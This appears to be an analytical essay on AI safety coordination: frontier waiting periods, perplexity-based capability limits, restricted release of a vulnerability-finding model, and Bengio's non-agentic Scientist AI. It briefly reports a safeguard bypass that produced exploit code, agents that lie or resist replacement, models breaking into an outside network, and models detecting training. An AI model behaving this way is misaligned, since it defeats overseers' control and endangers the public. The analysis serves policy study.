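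The fifth principle comes closest to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in their model everyone knows where the safety threshold is. A law would have to define the threshold, and its position would determine which companies benefit. If legislators set a threshold that only the leader had already passed, they would protect its lead by holding back the other companies. If they set it beyond every existing AI system, the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up.

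Some of Amodei's other proposals count against the charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies that obey the law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. An industry that wanted to write its own rules would probably ask Congress instead to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

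Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but rejects the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also leads its competitors in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that its safety practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, rivals that copied everything Anthropic does would still be in danger. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first, though he thinks this works less well.

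The November elections improved the prospects for a law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders have called for an AI bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass one but that the White House might not welcome it. The president can veto the bill.

### Fourteen days alone, or ninety together

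Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles without a law requiring it to. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of a wait depends on how much the newest model helps. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, and carries on with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company normally does as much in a cycle as it would in 180 days with the old model. With a 14-day wait, it does 14 + 106 × 1.5 = 173 days' worth, or 4% less. The same calculation gives these losses for longer waits and more helpful models:

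| Wait | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast | New model makes research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
| 60 days | 17% | 33% |
| 90 days | 25% | 50% |

A waiting period therefore slows a company more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger, and barely affects a company whose models contribute little to research. It may also help safety work catch up, because safety staff can use the new model immediately. But a 14-day wait has a small effect in every case, and a company could reduce the effect further by saving the experiments that need the new model for day 15. It could also use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends. Evaluators inside the company would have a good chance of noticing this, but outsiders would have almost no chance.

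Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei would accept if every frontier company had to observe it. The difference is a rough indication of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. Amodei may also want to test a short wait first, since he describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, were partly meant to fix existing problems.

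Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI in November, so a six-week delay could put it out of first place for a while, but it would remain near the frontier.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. The effects of these moves may outlast a short delay, because a team that has lost its leaders does not return to full speed on a fixed date. However, competitors can see very little of this and cannot tell how much the moves slow Anthropic down.

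### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, perhaps with AI's help. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

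The proposal goes beyond Anthropic's waiting period, because a company that failed to show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit until it could show them. It also depends much more on competitors. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they did not promise to observe a limit alone. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal gives no company a reason to expect restraint from the others.

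They were more specific about measurement and suggested using perplexity, as Pachocki had eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.6 would do better, scoring 0.51.

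In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI systems get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly harness these abilities. He expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be. A general measure is attractive because tests for particular dangers can miss a capability nobody has thought of. He wants developers not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

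Models might reach the limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores that OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would take about seven weeks to cross the range that Pachocki singles out, rather than about 11 months. The companies would have to agree on a first limit quickly for it to restrain anyone.

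They would also need a common way to calculate the score. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which rivals do not have. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.70 and 0.56 per token, and the second wrongly seems much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. An independent evaluator could keep the test passages secret so that no company could train on them.

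### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Pachocki had accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's disclosure, which came within 12 days, is a small example of a rival following the company that went first, although neither company had promised to slow down.

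Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives the figures he used. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

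He also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it remains just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push honest companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another objection from Anthropic, that companies could use the time gained to find better ways to train. They might then move faster than before once the limit was lifted.

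The examples show that loss cannot be the only measure. Pachocki allowed for others when he wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and OpenAI had already held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August. Kaplan would add how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period. The two companies therefore disagree less about what to measure than their articles suggest, and neither has given a number at which it would stop.

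Companies could also agree to limit what they put into research instead of what comes out. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. They count doubtful cases as capability research, since companies would relabel their work to escape the limit. A limit on all of a company's work would be even harder to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and public access to models. A limit on capability research could cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and could stop a company from moving computing power from one model to another, as OpenAI did in August.

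Companies can get around a fixed allowance of computing power by using it more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. If a company needed half as much computing power each year for the same progress, regulators would have to halve its allowance every year to keep its pace steady.

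## Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview while rivals catch up

Most proposals for a coordinated slowdown concern how fast companies build new models. A company can also build a dangerous model and limit who uses it. The company gives up less this way than it would in a pause, because it can keep training models and can use the restricted one itself. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

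### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

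Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

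Anthropic restricted access to create a head start, because it expected other developers, some of them possibly less careful, to reach similar capabilities before long. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone, but it wanted to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

That condition concerned Anthropic's own safeguards, not its competitors' behaviour, so the restriction was unilateral. Anthropic set no date and no test for the safeguards to pass. Outsiders could easily see that the model was not on sale but could not predict when an equivalent would go on sale.

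### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its browser Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

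Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, where the people who fix flaws are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results by 22 May:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview reported finding | 6,202 |
| Flaws likely to be real and that severe | About 3,900 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | About 530 |
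| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The second figure is an extrapolation from 1,752 flaws that Anthropic and outside security firms had checked, of which 62% were real and that severe. Maintainers had therefore patched only about 2% of the serious flaws that the model had probably found. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since it had reported the flaws only recently, but it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

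The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. For some flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, which will later let anyone check that Anthropic had the details at the time. But a hash cannot show how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

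Even that number is uncertain. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's public count, which showed that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that it had reported by 22 May. The security company VulnCheck later found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in Anthropic's list of individual findings. Maintainers had at least doubled the number of repairs since May, but most of the flaws reported by then could still have been open.

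Companies repairing their own code moved faster, even with a less capable model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Opus 4.7 could not find the most sophisticated flaws, but much of the repair work evidently did not depend on early access to Mythos Preview. Hiring more staff for open-source projects might have improved security as much as restricting Mythos Preview for longer.

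### How long the head start lasted

The first comparable model arrived within weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, was already generally available. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good when given more guidance by its user.

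Mythos Preview may have kept an advantage in the stages of an attack that come after finding a flaw. In May, Anthropic reported that the model was the strongest on two new tests of turning flaws into working attacks. It was also the first to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without its safety classifiers. Only a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5.

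Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such models. It had since finished new ones, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the release. The US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the new safeguards, and nobody found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

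Anthropic kept some confinement with Fable 5 but changed its form. Anyone could use the model, but classifiers blocked requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which annoyed some customers. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks.

An attacker who wants to avoid such controls may prefer an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 16 October 2026, that such models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure.

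The three kinds of availability give very different lengths for the head start:

| What became available | Date in 2026 | Time after 7 April | Can the developer block or ban users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | By 30 April | At most 23 days | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 weeks | Yes |
| An open-weight equivalent | October or early November, if Epoch AI's estimate holds for Mythos Preview | 6 to 7 months | No |

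The last row is the least certain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI warned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend.

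Uren (2026) was premature in arguing on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had already settled the question of restricting access. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 was weaker than GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox as Mythos Preview did.

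Anthropic could not secure the full head start of six or seven months by itself, because that depended on every company with a comparable model keeping some control over its use. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards in April, attackers would have had such a tool within weeks, however strictly Anthropic vetted its own customers.

Defenders also need part of that time to deliver their fixes, because attackers can still exploit a fixed flaw on the computers of users who have not received the update. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

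### The government order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

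Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that rival systems could do the same. In its tests, GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Claude Opus 4.8 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic added that all safeguards in the industry had some weakness of this kind, and that the government would therefore stop nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

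Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government released little about its evidence. But a reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen the Amazon report also thought other models were as capable and considered the order an overreaction.

If they were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, and it deprived defenders of a useful tool. Project Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government restored it to a group of American organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

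Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A government that restricts all the leading companies in its country can stop users from switching between them, which no company can do alone. However, the American government could not give the same instructions to Z.ai or Moonshot, which are Chinese companies.

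After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could learn the method.

Comparing a bypass with existing tools is reasonable, but it also ties one company's standard to the least careful company's product. If someone released an unprotected model as capable as Mythos 5, the same bypass of Fable 5 would get a lower score, even though Fable 5 would be no safer. OpenAI's adjustment clause creates a similar problem.

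### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking skills

A developer of open-weight models cannot vet its users, so it has to limit a model before releasing it. Beijing-based Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November.

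Without the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points more than its predecessor. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement. The company still says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, so the commercial cost was probably small.

Kimi K3 nearly matched leading Western models on popular benchmarks in July, but a British test found it far behind them in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. Such a weakness offers only brief protection if the next version can go from 33% to 81% in about three months, even after its developer deliberately held it back.

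Removing a skill has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because users who have the weights can often reverse refusal training. Some open-weight models hardly refuse at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

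Whether Moonshot reduced risk depends on what it would otherwise have done. Publishing the weaker version was safer than publishing the original, but riskier than publishing nothing, because it gave everyone with enough computing power a much better hacking model than Kimi K3. Moonshot also cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro if the model's remaining skills prove more dangerous than it expected, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June when the government objected.

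### When users can switch models

Limiting what a system can reach protects people from that system regardless of what rivals do. Suppose a developer keeps its own model off the internet, which cuts the yearly chance that the model breaks into an outside network from 4% to 1%. That reduction is the same whether competitors release ten equivalent models or none.

Vetting users does not stop a model from taking unsanctioned actions. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, yet it accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. Isolation does not replace vetting, because a model without internet access can still write an attack for a person to carry out.

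Limits on users protect the public only until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Moonshot's figures illustrate this. Suppose an attacker's best alternative is an open-weight model that scores 70% on the same test. By removing hacking data, Moonshot lowers the best score available to that attacker from 90.5% to 81%. If the alternative scores 88%, the attacker uses it instead and loses only 2.5 points. Once another open-weight model reaches 90.5%, removing the data makes no difference to that attacker.

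Price does little to deter attackers from switching models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model.

Competitors therefore largely determine how long the benefit of restricting access lasts, but defenders can make some of it permanent by fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and an attacker who switches to GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.3 still cannot use them against anyone who has installed the update.

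## Scientist AI while competitors deploy agents

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build powerful non-agentic AI rather than confine agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. A developer could build one without its competitors' agreement, but if they kept selling agents, how much good it did would depend on what people used it for.

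### How Scientist AI would answer a question

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the misbehaviour of current agents to their training. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may resist being replaced even though nobody gave it that aim.

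Scientist AI would learn to explain and predict. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data and estimate how probable each one is. Its inference machine would then use those theories to work out how likely an answer is to be true.

Suppose people in a village are falling ill from their well water. The world model assigns a 70% probability to bacteria as the cause and 30% to a pesticide. Boiling the water has a 95% chance of working against bacteria and a 5% chance against the pesticide. The inference machine combines these figures and gives boiling a 68% chance of working (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). A system that considered only the more likely cause would estimate 95%, and the villagers might not look for another well. If they boil the water and still fall ill, the probability of bacteria drops from 70% to about 11%.

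Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero thinks agency depends on intelligence, the pursuit of goals and affordances (the actions open to a system), and it wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Bengio adds in *Introducing LawZero* that the system should have no memory or internal state, so that it could not carry a plan from one question to the next.

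Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank. Bengio and his coauthors suggest asking Scientist AI what would happen if it did not exist, so that its forecast cannot depend on the effects of its own publication.

### Keeping goals out of training

In July 2026, LawZero published a more exact account of how to train such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main requirements.

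The first, contextualization, is to record who said what. The system learns that someone wrote on a forum on 3 May that a vaccine is dangerous, rather than that the vaccine is dangerous, and it has to explain why a person would write that. Only measurements, computations, proved statements and hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate may be phrased as plain facts. The system should therefore learn about people's goals and opinions without adopting them.

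The other requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward an answer for what happens after someone uses it. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter them. Scientist AI would be scored only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, so flattery would not raise its score.

The system can answer at once or reason more slowly. In the slower mode, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system estimates how likely each one is to be true. If a task requires an action, such as a web search, separate code that people can inspect performs it.

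The code also includes a guardrail, which compares the probability of harm, *p*, if the system gives an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The comparison uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the probability is 1% when the system withholds the answer and 5% when it gives it, the log-odds are −4.60 and −2.94, a difference of about 1.65. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

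This rule scores an increase in a small risk by how many times larger the risk becomes. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% scores 2.3, while a rise from 50% to 60% scores only 0.4. An operator who used one threshold for every kind of harm could block trivial risks and let serious ones through.

### What the proof covers

Bengio and his coauthors prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. One assumption is that dangerous systems are extremely rare among those that training could produce. They argue for this assumption but do not prove it.

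They argue that a system could not cause serious harm by chance, because it would have to understate the danger in many answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 such answers, and each has a one in ten chance of arising from ordinary error. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 occurring together is one in 10²⁰. A shared cause could make that far more likely. Rewarding the system for the effects of its answers could create one, so the training excludes such rewards.

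The proof concerns hidden goals inside the system. It does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse honest answers. The system is limited by its data, so even an honest one will miss a new danger if the data contain no sign of it.

Misuse could undo Scientist AI's non-agentic design. Someone could ask it how to reach a goal, do what it suggests, report the result and ask again, so that the person and the system together act as an agent. If a program took the person's place, nobody would have to approve each step. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that preventing this would take technical guardrails, security and law, so LawZero would have to confine its own system too.

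Nobody has yet shown that a complete Scientist AI works. The 2026 paper states what text labelling has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

LawZero's researchers have published one experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. All the models could answer easily, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn to tell random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. This supports LawZero's worries about current models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI, its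 proposed alternative.

Bengio and his coauthors also predicted in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because it would get closer to the one correct probability for each answer. They contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more deceptive as they grow. If the prediction is right, a race to build the largest Scientist AI would be much less dangerous than the present race. LawZero would have to train large versions to test the prediction.

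### LawZero's money and plans

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation two months after its launch, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia in July. Nvidia's chief executive did not favour Amodei's plan for a slowdown, but Scientist AI, like agents, needs processors.

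The largest sum came on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, LawZero (2026) announced. 

The money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). In a February declaration about reducing their dependence on foreign technology, the two governments had named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026). Neither government needed the consent of the United States or China to fund LawZero.

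The sum, worth a little over US$200 million, is large for a safety nonprofit but small for a frontier developer. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered defenders about half that amount in free use of a single model. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' agents, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero hopes to work with AI companies such as Cohere and might eventually offer a new model as an alternative to ChatGPT and Claude.

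### Whose consent each use needs

The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI to speed up science, to check the actions of agents, and to help researchers build smarter AI safely. It could also replace some agents outright or warn governments of danger. These uses depend on other people to very different degrees:

| Use | Who has to cooperate | Effect if rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Offering answers instead of an agent | Only the developer | Removes at most that developer's share of the risk |
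| Guardrail | Whoever operates each agent | Limits harm from the guarded agents only |
| Science and defence | People who apply the results | Can help everyone |
| Safety research | Developers who adopt the methods | Helps wherever a developer uses them |
| Forecasts of danger | Governments that believe them and act | None, unless a government changes what rivals do |

A developer can replace its agent with Scientist AI without anyone's consent, but doing so alone achieves little. If ten developers cause equal shares of the danger, one developer's replacement removes at most a tenth of it, and may remove almost nothing if its customers switch to the other nine developers' agents. LawZero does not sell a frontier agent that it could withdraw, so nearly all the benefit it provides has to come from the other uses of Scientist AI.

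### Guardrails and the developers without them

A guardrail reduces the harm from an agent regardless of what other operators do, but only if someone installs it on that agent. Suppose ten developers run equally dangerous agents, and six install a guardrail that blocks 95% of harmful actions. The four agents without it still cause 40% of the original harm, and the six with it cause another 3% (60% × 5%), so 43% remains.

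This table gives the share of harm that remains for different guardrails and levels of adoption:

| Developers with the guardrail | It blocks 80% | It blocks 95% | It blocks 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 52% | 43% | 40% |
| 8 of 10 | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Perfecting the guardrail for the six developers lowers the remaining harm only from 43% to 40%, while persuading the other four to install the imperfect one lowers it to 5%. Even a guardrail that blocks only 80% of dangerous actions prevents more harm if all ten developers use it than a perfect one does if only six use it. LawZero may therefore prevent more harm by making its guardrail cheap and convenient than by making it catch the last few dangerous actions.

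False alarms could be the guardrail's main inconvenience. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless actions and nine or ten harmful ones, or roughly a hundred false alarms for every harmful action blocked. Anthropic's customers have already complained about cautious classifiers in Fable 5. If annoyed customers moved a tenth of all agent work from guarded to unguarded agents, the remaining harm in the first example would rise from 43% to about 53%.

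Checking agents with a guardrail also takes computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents does. LawZero has not published how much computing power its guardrail needs, or any measurements of how often it blocks harm or raises false alarms. LawZero also has to show that the guardrail can recognise a dangerous plan by an agent more capable than itself.

Organizations that use an agent can sometimes install a guardrail themselves. A hospital that rents an agent could put LawZero's guardrail between the agent and patient records, provided the hospital can see and block the agent's actions. LawZero wants to give that control to the people who use AI. But the hospital cannot guard a model that is still in training. Only OpenAI could have installed a guardrail on its models that broke into Hugging Face, because it had not yet released them. Criminals who run open-weight models will not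 install a guardrail.

Someone could also make guardrails compulsory. The agreements that American AI companies are discussing could require them, and so could a law.

### Results that help everyone

Scientific discoveries need the least cooperation from rivals. If Scientist AI helped researchers find a malaria drug, the drug would work just as well even if competitors deployed agents. That drug would be a benefit of AI but wouldn't reduce its risk. Defensive research can do both. A better vaccine against an engineered disease, like the repairs to Firefox, would protect people whichever AI system the attacker had used.

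Safety research is harder to spread because other developers have to adopt its methods. A free technique that reveals an agent's hidden aims and uses 1% more computing power might spread quickly. A technique that doubles the cost of training probably would not, unless a law required it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast enough progress on safety can make racing unprofitable even for a firm that does not trust its rival. LawZero could contribute to that progress even if no one promises to slow down. But to change other companies' incentives, its methods would have to work on the agents those companies build, not only on Scientist AI.

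Published research can also help competitors build better agents. A world model that accurately predicts the effects of actions is what an agent needs to plan well. LawZero could keep such results secret, but that would make them harder for outside researchers to check.

### Forecasts as warnings

A forecast that all developers trusted might settle their disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and persuade some of them to slow down. Governments could also become more willing to act if a system with no stake in the outcome estimated a high probability of disaster.

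A Scientist AI's forecasts of AI catastrophe would be hard to trust. An operator can test its forecasts of elections or harvests against thousands of results, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to test it against. A system that is accurate about common events may still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened.

Successful warnings are also hard to verify. Suppose Scientist AI puts the chance of a disaster at 30% if nobody hears the forecast. A government hears it, intervenes, and no disaster follows. The forecast may have been right, but critics can say that the danger never existed. Predicting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast removes the incentive to manipulate people, but nobody can observe that world to check the prediction.

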